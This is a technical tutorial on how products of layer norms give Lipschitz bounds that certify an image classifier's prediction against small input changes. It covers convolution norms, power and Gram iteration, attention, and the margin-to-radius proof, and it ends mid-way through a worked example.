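# Lipschitz bounds on deep networks: when the norms of the layers guarantee that a predicted class cannot change

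## What the guarantee says and the terms it needs

A Lipschitz bound on a neural network is a number that limits how fast the network's outputs can change as its input changes. If the network sorts inputs into classes, the bound can guarantee that no change to a given input smaller than a certain size will change the predicted class. One way to get a bound with little computation is to calculate the most that each layer can amplify a change and multiply the results.

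### Why testing is not enough

A change too small for a person to see can make an image classifier switch its answer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that makes a network output a chosen other class. The procedure succeeded on every network they studied and every image they tried. They altered a set of pictures so slightly that each looked the same as its original, yet AlexNet, then a leading network for recognising photographs, labelled every altered picture "ostrich". They called such altered inputs adversarial examples.

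Random noise is a poor way to find adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits until the digits were hardly readable, and the network still labeled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes roughly one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

A tester can use the strongest known attacks instead of noise. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a network that correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy falls to 0% under attacks that may shift each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. These failures are conclusive because anyone can check the altered images. If the known attacks fail, a better one may still succeed, so ruling out every possible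 change takes a proof. Salvatore and colleagues therefore treat accuracy under attack as an upper bound on the true figure. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in which researchers propose a defence and show that it stops the known attacks, but stronger or merely better-tuned attacks later weaken it.

### Layers, logits and margins

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, usually between 0 and 1. In the simplest kind of network, each layer multiplies its input list by a matrix of weights, adds some constants (the biases), and applies an activation function to each number. The most common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next. Training adjusts the weights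 and biases. A layer adds the same biases whatever its input, so they cancel when one compares two inputs and play no part in the bounds.

The last layer gives one number per class, the logit, and the classifier picks the class with the highest logit. The logit margin is the highest logit minus the second highest. If a picture gets 4.2 for "cat", 3.0 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 1.2. When the true class is known, as in training and testing, the margin instead means the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, and it is negative when the classifier is wrong.

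The margin measures how far the scores must move before the predicted class changes. The distance the image must move also depends on how fast the scores respond to changes in the image.

### Distances and Lipschitz constants

A radius means little unless the reader knows which distance it refers to. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. Maximum-coordinate distance is the largest absolute difference in any single coordinate. The two can differ greatly in high dimensions. If all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image shift by 8/255, the maximum-coordinate distance is about 0.03 and the Euclidean distance is about 1.74. Certification from layer norms usually works with Euclidean distance, and any distance given without a label in this report is Euclidean.

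The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. The function 3x has constant 3. ReLU has constant 1, because it never moves two numbers further apart. The function x² has no finite constant over all numbers, since it gets steeper without limit, but between 0 and 1 its constant is 2. A global Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs, while a local one holds in a stated neighbourhood of one input.

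The Lipschitz constant of a layer's matrix, called the norm of the layer, is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply a vector's length. A matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has norm 3, because it triples the length of vectors along the first axis and stretches no vector by more. When lengths are Euclidean, this norm is called the spectral norm. It equals the largest of the matrix's singular values, which are its stretching factors along a particular set of perpendicular directions.

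A layer's norm measures its weights. It is unrelated to layer normalisation, an operation in many networks that rescales the numbers passing through them to a common average and spread. If anything, layer normalisation makes a bound harder to obtain because, as Brau and colleagues point out, its amplification grows without limit as the spread of the numbers it rescales approaches zero.

The Lipschitz constant of two functions applied in succession is at most the product of their constants (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). If one layer can at most triple a change and the next can at most double it, the two together can multiply it by at most six, and a ReLU between them does not raise that limit. Applying the rule to a whole network gives the product bound. This bound exists for ordinary feed-forward networks built from standard layers, but the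 attention layers in transformers, the design behind most language models, have no finite global constant in their usual form.

The product of the layers' norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and the true constant may be much smaller. People use the bound anyway because the true constant is so hard to compute. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training robust classifiers, notes in its background section that computing it exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method avoids running times that grow extremely fast with network size.

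### The guarantee

If the logit margin is large compared with the product of the layers' norms, no small change to the input can alter the predicted class.

With L for the product bound and Euclidean distance throughout, the class stays the same for every change shorter than

certified radius = logit margin / (√2 × L).

The factor √2 appears because a single change to the input can lower the leading logit and raise its rival at the same time. The certified radius is the distance within which the class provably cannot change. For the picture with a margin of 1.2 and a network whose two layers have norms 3 and 2, L is 6 and the certified radius is 1.2 / (1.414 × 6), or about 0.14.

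That is close to 0.141, which Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, takes as the standard radius for a CIFAR-10 network. This small distance allows one colour value of one pixel to move by 36 of its 255 steps, or every value in the image to move by about two thirds of a step. The changes of 8/255 in every value that defeated the network in Salvatore and colleagues' work can be about twelve times as long.

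The check takes little computation because the product of the layer norms depends only on the weights, so it can be computed once for all inputs, and the margin comes from the network's ordinary forward pass. Murray puts the check at milliseconds per input. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers introduce small rounding errors.

Margins from different networks cannot be compared without knowing L, which limits how fast each network's scores can change. Brau and colleagues' tutorial gives an example. They tracked the margin as a CIFAR-10 image moved towards the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. In an ordinary ResNet-56, a common image network, the margin started at 10.2 and fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. By the formula above, that network's Lipschitz constant is at least about 100. A second network, designed to have a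 constant of at most 1, had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.34. Its margin was thirty times smaller, but it kept its answer over more than three times the distance.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A large enough margin proves that the class cannot change nearby, but if the margin is too small, an adversarial example may exist or the bound may be too pessimistic. Suppose the product for the cat picture were 600 instead of 6. The certified radius would shrink to 0.0014, yet the nearest image with a different class might still lie at a distance of 1. The certified radius is a lower bound on that true distance and can be far smaller. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, warn that the product of layer constants "can be very loose, leading to an extremely small certified radius". Szegedy and colleagues had already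 noted in 2013 that large bounds do not show that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds rule them out.

### Robust, certifiable and correct

A prediction is robust at a given distance if every input within that distance gets the same class. It is certifiable if a computation can prove that it is robust at some distance. Brau and colleagues stress that a classifier can have either property without the other. A network trained on heavily altered images may be very hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier, which draws a flat boundary between classes, is trivial to certify because an exact formula gives the distance from any input to the boundary. But if the inputs lie close to the boundary, the certified distances are tiny and the classifier is easy to fool.

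A certificate also doesn't establish that the prediction is right. If a network confidently labels a cat "dog", the certificate guarantees only that it will keep the label "dog" throughout the neighbourhood. In *Position*, a paper on certificates and security, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the extreme case of a classifier that outputs the same class for every input. Every input passes certification, but the classifier is useless. They also note that if someone tampers with an image before it reaches the network, the resulting wrong class can be certified just as the right one could. The radius measures the distance to the nearest change of class, which for a tampered image may be the distance back to the correct class. They conclude that a user cannot tell from a certificate whether an input has been attacked, and add that an attacker who can read the certificates learns where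 searching is pointless.

Their objection is to how people present certificates, not to the mathematics. If a genuine image is classified correctly with a certified radius of 0.14, no attacker restricted to changes shorter than 0.14 can make the network misclassify it. But when the network is in use, nobody has the true label. Test sets do have labels, so researchers score classifiers by certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly *and* certifies at a stated radius or more. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 500 of those have a certified radius of at least 0.141. Its certified robust accuracy at that radius is 50%, however many of the 200 misclassified images also have large radii. The classifier with one fixed output would score 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes.

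Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on the share of test inputs whose predictions are both correct and robust, because some robust predictions fail the check. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the same share, because some fragile predictions survive the attacks tried. The true share lies between the two figures if both use the same radius and the same kind of distance. For an ordinary network, the certified figure can be near zero, which makes the range almost useless and leaves the attacks as the only evidence.

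### Origin and alternatives

The idea of multiplying layer bounds to explain this fragility goes back to the paper that named adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues bounded how much each layer could amplify a change in its input, and took the product of these bounds as a conservative measure of the whole network's instability. They calculated the bounds for the layers of AlexNet. They also proposed penalizing each layer's bound during training, which they hoped might reduce errors on new data, but they reported no experiment with it. They did not divide a margin by the product to get a radius for a particular image.

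Adversarial training, formal verification and randomised smoothing are alternatives to a Lipschitz certificate. Adversarial training trains the network on inputs altered in the most damaging ways an attack can find, which makes it harder to fool but gives no guarantee. Formal verification uses a solver to check the network and the permitted changes as a system of constraints. It can determine exactly whether the predicted class can change for one input, but takes too long on large networks. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, so it requires many runs of the network, and its guarantee holds with high probability. A Lipschitz certificate needs one run and involves no chance, and Hu and colleagues have built networks of one to two billion parameters that provide it. However, the size of the change it can certify depends on how tight the bound on L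 is.

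## How much a single layer can amplify a change

The product bound multiplies one number from each layer, either the layer's Lipschitz constant or an upper bound on it. Overestimating the constant only shrinks the certified radius, but underestimating it can make the certificate false. For some layers a formula gives the constant or a bound, and others need an iterative calculation. The usual form of attention has no constant that holds for all inputs.

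### Dense layers

A dense layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, whose norm depends on how we measure distance. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2021) lists the standard formulas for the norm under three distance measures. The table applies them to the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), which turns the input (x, y) into (3x, 4x + 5y).

| Distance | Norm of the layer | Value here | A change that reaches it |
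|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | Largest column sum of absolute weights | 7 | (1, 0) becomes (3, 4) |
| Euclidean | Largest singular value | √45 ≈ 6.71 | (1, 1) becomes (3, 9) |
| Maximum-coordinate | Largest row sum of absolute weights | 9 | (1, 1) becomes (3, 9) |

The singular values can be found by hand from the transpose of the matrix times the matrix itself. This product has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). It stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 45 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 5. The singular values are the square roots of these factors, about 6.71 and 2.24.

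Row and column sums take a single pass through the weights, so they are faster to compute than singular values. Liang and Huang point out that the norms can differ only by limited factors, and conclude that the sums can serve the same purpose. That may be reasonable for a training penalty, but the factors matter for a certificate, because the spectral norm of a matrix with n columns can be as much as √n times its largest column sum, or about 32 times for 1,000 columns. A better bound on the spectral norm is the square root of the product of the largest column sum and the largest row sum, which is √63, or about 7.9, in the example.

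### Convolutions

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, across an image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. A colour image has three channels, one for each colour value, while images inside a network often have 64 or more. The kernel has a separate weight for every combination of grid position, input channel and output channel.

A convolution is still linear, so a matrix represents it. The matrix acts on the image unrolled into one long list, and each row holds the weights for one output number. For 64 channels on a 32 by 32 image, the matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns. A 3×3 kernel supplies only 36,864 weights, and the rest of the matrix's more than four billion entries are repeats of those weights or zeros. The norm of the layer is the largest singular value of this matrix, but the matrix is too large for a direct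 calculation.

*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) gives an exact shortcut for computing the norm of a convolutional layer with circular padding, which fills in missing pixels beyond one edge of the image with pixels from the opposite edge. When the input is a wave, seen as a regular pattern of stripes, such a layer keeps the stripes' width and direction but can make them stronger or weaker and may also shift them. For example, a kernel that subtracts from each pixel its right-hand neighbour turns a constant image into zeros but doubles an image whose columns alternate between 1 and −1. No image is amplified more than that, so the norm is 2.

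With a single channel, the singular values of the layer are the amplification factors at all the frequencies that fit on the image. The two-dimensional Fourier transform of the kernel gives them directly. With m input and m output channels, each frequency has an m×m matrix that mixes the channels, and the singular values of all these small matrices together are the singular values of the layer. The calculation for an n×n image therefore goes as follows:

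1. Extend the kernel with zeros to the size of the image.
2. Take the Fourier transform for each of the m² pairs of input and output channels.
3. At each of the n² frequencies, collect the m² results into a matrix and compute its singular values.
4. Keep the largest value found at any frequency.

For the layer with 64 channels, 1,024 matrices of size 64×64 replace the single 65,536×65,536 matrix. This requires roughly a millionth of the operations, based on the counts that Sedghi and colleagues give. Their program for the whole calculation is two lines long.

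Most networks pad with zeros instead. The waves then change near the edges, so the frequency calculation is only an approximation. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) proposes a correction to the approximate singular values. A certificate needs only an upper bound on the norm, which we can get by surrounding the 32 by 32 image with a one-pixel border of zeros and running the frequency calculation at 34 by 34. A zero-padded 3×3 layer does the same thing as the circular layer on the larger image, except that it accepts only images with a blank border and omits the outputs along the border. Neither restriction can raise the norm.

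Many layers also have a stride, meaning the kernel moves two or more pixels at a time. According to *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), there is no known practical algorithm for listing all singular values of such a layer. But a layer with stride 2 computes a subset of the outputs of the same layer with stride 1, so the norm at stride 1 is an upper bound. For the other two distances, Liang and Huang derived exact formulas that allow for stride and zero padding, provided the image is large enough for the kernel. The largest row sum, for instance, is the highest total of absolute weights feeding any one output channel.

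### Why the reshaped kernel gives the wrong number

Spectral normalisation is a training method that divides each layer's weights by an estimate of their spectral norm. Early versions rearranged the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and computed the spectral norm of that instead of the much larger unrolled matrix.

A single-channel 3×3 kernel of ones shows the error. Its reshaped matrix is one row of nine ones, with norm √9 = 3, but the layer's true norm with circular padding is 9. On a constant image, every output is the sum of nine equal pixels, so the layer multiplies the image by nine. Each output sums nine pixels and each pixel feeds nine outputs, so the largest row and column sums of the layer's matrix are both 9, and the spectral norm is at most √(9 × 9) = 9. With zero padding, the norm on a 32 by 32 image drops only to about 8.95, because the kernel picks up zeros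 along the edges.

The reshaped matrix describes how one patch of the image becomes one output. It leaves out the overlap between patches, which lets a change to one pixel affect several outputs. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) shows that the true norm is at least the reshaped norm and at most √r times that norm, where r is the largest number of patches that share a pixel. For a 3×3 kernel with stride 1, a pixel can affect nine outputs, so r is 9 and the true norm is at most three times the reshaped norm. The kernel of ones reaches this factor of three. For a kernel with a single nonzero weight, the two norms are equal because each pixel affects only one output.

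Sedghi and colleagues acknowledge that the reshaped norm is a useful heuristic for training, but warn that it often differs greatly from the true norm. A certificate requires an upper bound, and the reshaped norm can be smaller than the true one. Over ten layers with 3×3 kernels, it could make the product bound too small by a factor of up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Multiplying each reshaped norm by √r makes the bound valid but somewhat loose. *Fantastic Four* (2019) tightens it by reshaping the kernel in four ways and taking the smallest of the four bounds.

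### Power iteration approaches from below

A certificate uses only the largest singular value, so computing all of them is wasteful. Power iteration is the classical way to estimate the largest one alone. It starts with a random vector of length 1 and repeats three steps:

1. Multiply the vector by the matrix. The length of the result is the current estimate.
2. Multiply the result by the transpose of the matrix.
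3. Rescale to length 1 and start again.

Each round multiplies the vector's component along the most stretched direction by the square of the largest singular value, and its other components by the squares of the smaller ones. The vector therefore turns towards the most stretched direction. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) and the starting vector (1, 0), the first three estimates of the largest singular value are 5, 6.672 and 6.7077, and the true value is 6.7082.

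Every estimate is the amplification of some vector, so none can exceed the norm, and the method approaches it from below. The method can also get stuck at too low a value. In the same example, if it starts from the direction (1, −1), step 2 leads back to (1, −1), and the estimate stays at 2.24, a third of the true value. A random start almost never hits such a direction exactly. Slow convergence is more common. If the two largest singular values are nearly equal, the vector turns very slowly and the estimate can remain too low for many rounds.

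The method remains popular because it doesn't require writing the matrix down, only multiplying by it and by its transpose. For a convolution, both are ordinary convolution operations, whatever the padding and stride. Tsuzuku and colleagues avoid programming the transpose by using the automatic gradients that deep learning libraries provide. The gradient of half the squared length of the output, taken with respect to the input vector, equals the result of step 2. During training, they run one round per update and keep the vector for the next, since the weights change little between updates. This adds about as much computation as one more image in each batch.

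They also found that power iteration can get stuck on batch normalisation, which this section covers below. Batch normalisation multiplies each channel by its own factor, so power iteration on that layer alone ends up with a vector that points along a single channel. If training later makes another channel's factor the largest, the vector has no component along that channel, and power iteration can't turn it that way. They added a little noise to the vector at each step so that it could.

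Certification requires an upper bound on how much a layer can amplify a change, so an estimate from below needs a correction. Tsuzuku and colleagues add an error term based on how much the estimate changed in the last round and on the number of inputs to the layer. The corrected value from one random start has only a little over a 20% chance of being an upper bound, but the largest corrected value from 128 independent starts has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of being too low.

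### Gram iteration approaches from above

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, introduced a method that needs no random start and gives an upper bound at every step. It begins with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. This equals the square root of the sum of all squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest singular value, but on its own it can be far too large. For the kernel of ones on a 32 by 32 image with circular padding, the unrolled matrix has a Frobenius norm of 96 and a spectral norm of 9.

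Gram iteration shrinks the excess by replacing the matrix with its transpose times itself. This squares every singular value and so widens the gap between the largest and the rest. After a few repetitions the largest contributes almost the whole Frobenius norm. Taking a square root for each repetition then returns the number to the original scale:

bound after t − 1 repetitions = (Frobenius norm of the t-th matrix)^(1/2^(t−1)).

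The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has a Frobenius norm of √50, or 7.071, which is an upper bound on its spectral norm. Multiplying the matrix's transpose by the matrix gives a new matrix with rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). Its Frobenius norm is 45.28, and the square root of that is a tighter bound, 6.729. Repeating the step gives rows (1025, 1000) and (1000, 1025) and a Frobenius norm of 2,025.2. Taking the square root twice gives a bound of 6.7083. The power-iteration estimate of 6.7077 is a lower bound, so the spectral norm lies in an interval 0.0006 wide.

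Repeated squaring soon produces numbers too large for a computer to store. Delattre and colleagues therefore divide the matrix by its Frobenius norm before each squaring, record the factors, and use them to rescale the result at the end. Without this rescaling, the result would not be an upper bound.

Gram iteration converges slowest when all singular values are equal, but even then its error is predictable. For a 64×64 matrix, the first bound is at worst 8 times too large, and after nine iterations it is at most 0.41% too large. In a comparison by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration matched the reference value to within rounding in fewer than 12 iterations, whereas power iteration had not converged after 2,000. These counts somewhat overstate Gram iteration's advantage, because each of its steps multiplies two matrices, while a step of power iteration only multiplies a matrix by a vector.

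Gram iteration also needs the matrix in explicit form, so running it on an unrolled convolution is impractical. Delattre and colleagues instead run it on the small matrices that the Fourier transform produces, all in parallel on a graphics processor, and take the largest result. A follow-up, *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024), extends the theorem to any starting norm for which the norm of a product of matrices never exceeds the product of their norms, such as the largest absolute row sum.

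Some networks make this work unnecessary, because their designers construct every layer to have a norm of at most one.

### Activations, pooling, batch normalisation and shortcuts

The constant of an activation function is its steepest slope. A layer that applies the function to each number separately has the same constant, however many numbers there are. The table gives constants for Euclidean distance. The constants for activation functions come from the 2026 review by Luo and colleagues, and most of the others come from Tsuzuku and colleagues.

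| Component | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| ReLU, tanh, softplus | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU and ELU, with the usual α below 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 |
| Swish | about 1.10 |
| GELU | about 1.13 |
| Softmax | 1/2 |
| Max-pooling, separate windows | 1 |
| Average pooling, separate k×k windows | 1/k |
| Pooling with overlapping windows | at most √r times the value for separate windows |
| Batch normalisation at test time | largest value of \|γ\| / √(σ² + ε) over the channels |
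| Residual block, x + φ(x) | at most 1 plus the constant of φ |

Luo and colleagues corrected the Lipschitz constants of sigmoid and softmax, which some earlier papers had given as 1. They proved the smaller constants and checked them by searching numerically for the steepest slope. Tsuzuku and colleagues had already given 1/4 for the sigmoid in 2018. The guarantee still held with the incorrect values, because a constant that is too large only loosens the bound.

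GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, can amplify a change because its slope peaks at about 1.13, when the input is near 1.4. Assuming that every activation has a Lipschitz constant of 1 will therefore underestimate the constant of a network with twelve GELU layers by a factor of up to 4.3.

Pooling layers summarise small windows of the image. Max-pooling keeps the largest number in each window, and if the windows do not overlap, it cannot move two images further apart. Average pooling over non-overlapping 2×2 windows at least halves any change. If windows overlap, one pixel can affect several outputs, so the factor √r from the convolution bound applies again, where r is the largest number of windows that share a pixel. Max-pooling with 3×3 windows and a stride of 2 has r = 4, so it can double a change.

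Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each channel using its mean and variance. During training these statistics come from the current batch of images, but at test time the network uses stored values, so the layer multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds a constant. In the table, γ is a learned scale, σ² the stored variance and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. A channel with γ = 1 and a variance of 0.01 has a factor of about 10, so leaving these layers out of the product can invalidate a certificate.

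Tsuzuku and colleagues recommend treating a convolution and the batch normalisation after it as one linear layer. Suppose the convolution multiplies one channel by 4 and another by 0.5, and the normalisation then multiplies the same channels by 0.25 and 2. The separate norms are 4 and 2, so multiplying them gives a bound of 8, but the combined layer leaves both channels unchanged and has norm 1.

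A residual block adds its input to the output of a branch of layers, φ. A change in the input reaches the sum both directly and through the branch, and the two resulting changes can point the same way, so the block's constant is at most 1 plus the branch's constant. The true constant can be lower. If the branch outputs −x/2, the block halves its input and has a constant of 0.5, although the bound is 1.5. Sixteen blocks whose branches each have constant 1 multiply the network's bound by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Luo and colleagues extended the rule to networks with arbitrary shortcuts by multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding the products. Where all paths meet at a single point, they recommend bounding the parts before and after it separately and multiplying the two bounds, as the tighter choice.

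### Attention has no global constant

Transformers process a sequence of tokens, which are vectors representing pieces of text or patches of an image. In an attention layer, each token's output is a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. To compute the weights, the layer multiplies the tokens by learned matrices, takes dot products between the resulting vectors, and applies softmax to turn these scores into weights that sum to 1. The input therefore determines both the weights and the vectors being averaged.

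Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, under any of the usual distances. Their argument works even if each token is a single number. For example, suppose the tokens are 0, s and −s, with s positive and all learned weights equal to 1. The first token's dot products are all zero, so its output is the plain average of the three tokens. If that token moves slightly above zero, its scores for the other two become unequal, and the average shifts towards s. The first token's output changes at a rate of (2s² + 1)/3, where 2s²/3 is the variance of the three tokens. The rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. It has no upper bound because s can be arbitrarily large. They also showed that adding biases does not make the Lipschitz constant finite.

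Real images have bounded pixel values, and on a bounded set of inputs the Lipschitz constant is finite, but its size is still a problem. Luo and colleagues collect several bounds that hold within a given distance of an input. One grows with n(n + 1) for n tokens and with the square of the input's norm. A common vision transformer uses 197 tokens, so n(n + 1) is 39,006, before accounting for the weights or the input's norm. A later bound grows roughly as √n, but still with the square of the inputs' size.

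Layer normalisation, which transformers apply around attention, can also greatly amplify a change because it divides by the spread of a token's numbers, which can be tiny. Without a safeguard, it turns the tokens (0, 0.001) and (0.001, 0) into (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 2,000 times further apart. Practical versions add a small constant, often 0.00001, to the variance, which limits the amplification to a factor of about 316. The resulting Lipschitz bound is finite but hardly useful, as two such layers already contribute a factor of 100,000. Batch normalisation uses fixed divisors at test time, so its amplification does not depend on the input.

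Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the dot product in attention with the negative squared distance between tokens. They proved that this L2 attention has a finite global Lipschitz constant if the layer uses the same learned matrix on both sides of the comparison, but not if the two matrices can differ freely. Their bound for Euclidean distance grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. Their bound for maximum-coordinate distance grows logarithmically, and numerical tests suggested that this bound becomes tight for long sequences.

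A finite Lipschitz constant may still be too large to certify any prediction. An attention layer runs several smaller attention operations, called heads, in parallel. With 197 tokens and heads of width 64, the Euclidean bound for L2 attention is about 24 times a product of weight norms. If that product is 1, adding a shortcut connection raises the bound for each block to about 25, and the product bound for twelve such blocks is about 25¹², or 6 × 10¹⁶.

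Brau and colleagues describe other replacements. A lighter method keeps dot products but rescales the attention scores during training. LipsFormer, a redesigned transformer, replaces every component that lacks a finite Lipschitz constant. It compares tokens by a scaled cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them and not on their lengths. Its normalisation subtracts the average without dividing by the spread, and its residual branches have adjustable weights.

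*Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (Margaryan and Hamelryck, 2026) uses linear layers that store the weights of circular convolutions directly as frequency coefficients, so their exact spectral norms can be found with almost no computation. In a small vision transformer, these layers improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and used fewer parameters than the layers they replaced. The paper describes the resulting Lipschitz bounds and certificates as geometric diagnostics, not as guarantees of robustness.

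As of 2026, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They think Lipschitz versions of attention currently do more to stabilise training than to certify predictions.

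## From layer norms and the logit margin to a certified radius

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The predicted class therefore cannot change until the input has moved by at least the certified radius, which is the logit margin divided by √2 × L. Both results have short proofs.

### The product rule

Suppose a function f has Lipschitz constant L₁, and a function g that takes f's output as its input has constant L₂. For any two inputs u and v,

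‖g(f(u)) − g(f(v))‖ ≤ L₂ × ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L₂ × L₁ × ‖u − v‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first inequality applies the constant of g to the points f(u) and f(v). The second applies the constant of f to u and v. The combined function therefore has a constant of at most L₁ × L₂. A third layer multiplies this bound by its own constant in the same way, and so on to any depth.

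The proof works for any of the usual distances, as long as we use the same one throughout. Multiplying one layer's spectral norm by the next layer's largest row sum can give a number below the network's Euclidean Lipschitz constant.

The product must include the Lipschitz constant of every step between the original input and the logits. Many programs subtract the mean from the pixel values and divide by the standard deviation before the first layer. Dividing by 0.25 has a Lipschitz constant of 4, so omitting that step makes the radius four times too large when measured in the original pixel values.

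Some networks send the same input through two branches and concatenate the outputs. The squared length of the change in the combined output is the sum of the squared lengths of the changes in each branch, so branches with Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂ have a combined constant of at most √(L₁² + L₂²). Tsuzuku and colleagues use this rule alongside the product rule for layers applied in sequence. For constants 3 and 4, the branch rule gives 5 and the product rule gives 12.

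In a deep network, the product is very sensitive to the size of its factors. The table assumes that all layers have the same constant. Its last column gives the margin that a 50-layer network needs for a certified radius of 0.141, the standard radius for CIFAR-10.

| Constant of each layer | Product over 10 layers | Product over 50 layers | Margin needed with 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
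| 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.33 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | 23 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ |

With 50 layers that each have Lipschitz constant 2, even a margin of 10 gives a radius of only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. The smallest change an ordinary image file can record, one step in one colour value, has length 0.004, so this certificate doesn't cover any possible change to a stored image. To keep the product over 50 equal layers below 2, each layer's constant must stay below about 1.014.

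### From the margin to the radius

The predicted class jumps at the decision boundary, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, a classifier that predicts more than one class has no Lipschitz constant. The logits do have one, so the proof uses them. It first determines how far the logits must move before the class changes, and then how far the input must move to shift them that much.

The picture from the earlier example has a logit of 4.2 for "cat", 3.0 for "dog" and less for everything else. The prediction can change to "dog" only if the gap of 1.2 closes. The shortest change to the logits that closes it lowers "cat" by 0.6 and raises "dog" by 0.6, so that both equal 3.6. The length of this change is √(0.6² + 0.6²) = 1.2/√2 ≈ 0.85. Lowering "cat" alone would take a change of length 1.2.

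The same calculation works for any margin m. If the leading logit falls by a and a rival rises by b, the gap between them closes by a + b. Since (a − b)² is never negative, (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²), and therefore

a + b ≤ √2 × √(a² + b²).

The second square root is the length of the change in these two logits, and changes in the other logits can only increase the total length. Closing a gap of m therefore takes a logit change of length at least m/√2. The gap between the predicted class and every other class is at least m, so no class can overtake it with a shorter change.

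An input change of length r moves the logits by at most L × r. If r is less than m/(√2 × L), the logits move by less than m/√2. That is too little for any other logit to reach the predicted class's logit, so the prediction cannot change.

The factor √2 comes from geometry. On a graph with the "cat" logit on one axis and the "dog" logit on the other, ties lie on the diagonal, and the distance from a point to the diagonal is the difference of its coordinates divided by √2. L limits how fast the whole list of logits can move, so when two of them move equally fast, neither can move faster than L/√2. The factor would be 2 if one logit could fall at rate L while the other rose at rate L.

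The two logits can tie when the change to the input is exactly as long as the certified radius. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore states the guarantee only for strictly shorter changes. Brau and colleagues also include changes of exactly that length, which is correct only if the classifier breaks ties in favor of the original class.

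Many classifiers pass the logits through softmax to get probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the certificate can be computed from the logits, as Tsuzuku and colleagues note. Including softmax can only shrink the radius. If "cat" and "dog" were the only classes, their probabilities would be 77% and 23%, a margin of 0.54. Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so it would lower L from 6 to 3, and the radius would be 0.127 instead of 0.141. The reduction is greater for confident predictions, because the margin between two probabilities can never exceed 1.

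In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) set the certified radius to zero for wrong predictions. Certified robust accuracy is then the share of test images whose true-class margin is large enough to guarantee the stated radius. If L is 1 and the stated radius is 0.141, the margin must be at least about 0.2. Some training losses directly target this threshold.

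### A worked example

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes is small enough for us to compare the certificate with the true distance. The first layer has a weight matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), no bias, and a ReLU. The second layer has a weight matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and biases 0 and 0.2. The input is (1, 0.5).

1. The first layer turns (1, 0.5) into (2, 0.5). Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone.
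2. The second layer gives the logits 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and 2 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. The network predicts the first class with a margin of 0.8.
3. The first layer has norm 2. The second layer has norm √2, because its columns are perpendicular and each has length √2. ReLU contributes a factor of 1, so the product bound is 2√2, or about 2.83.
4. The certified radius is 0.8 / (√2 × 2√2) = 0.8/4 = 0.2.

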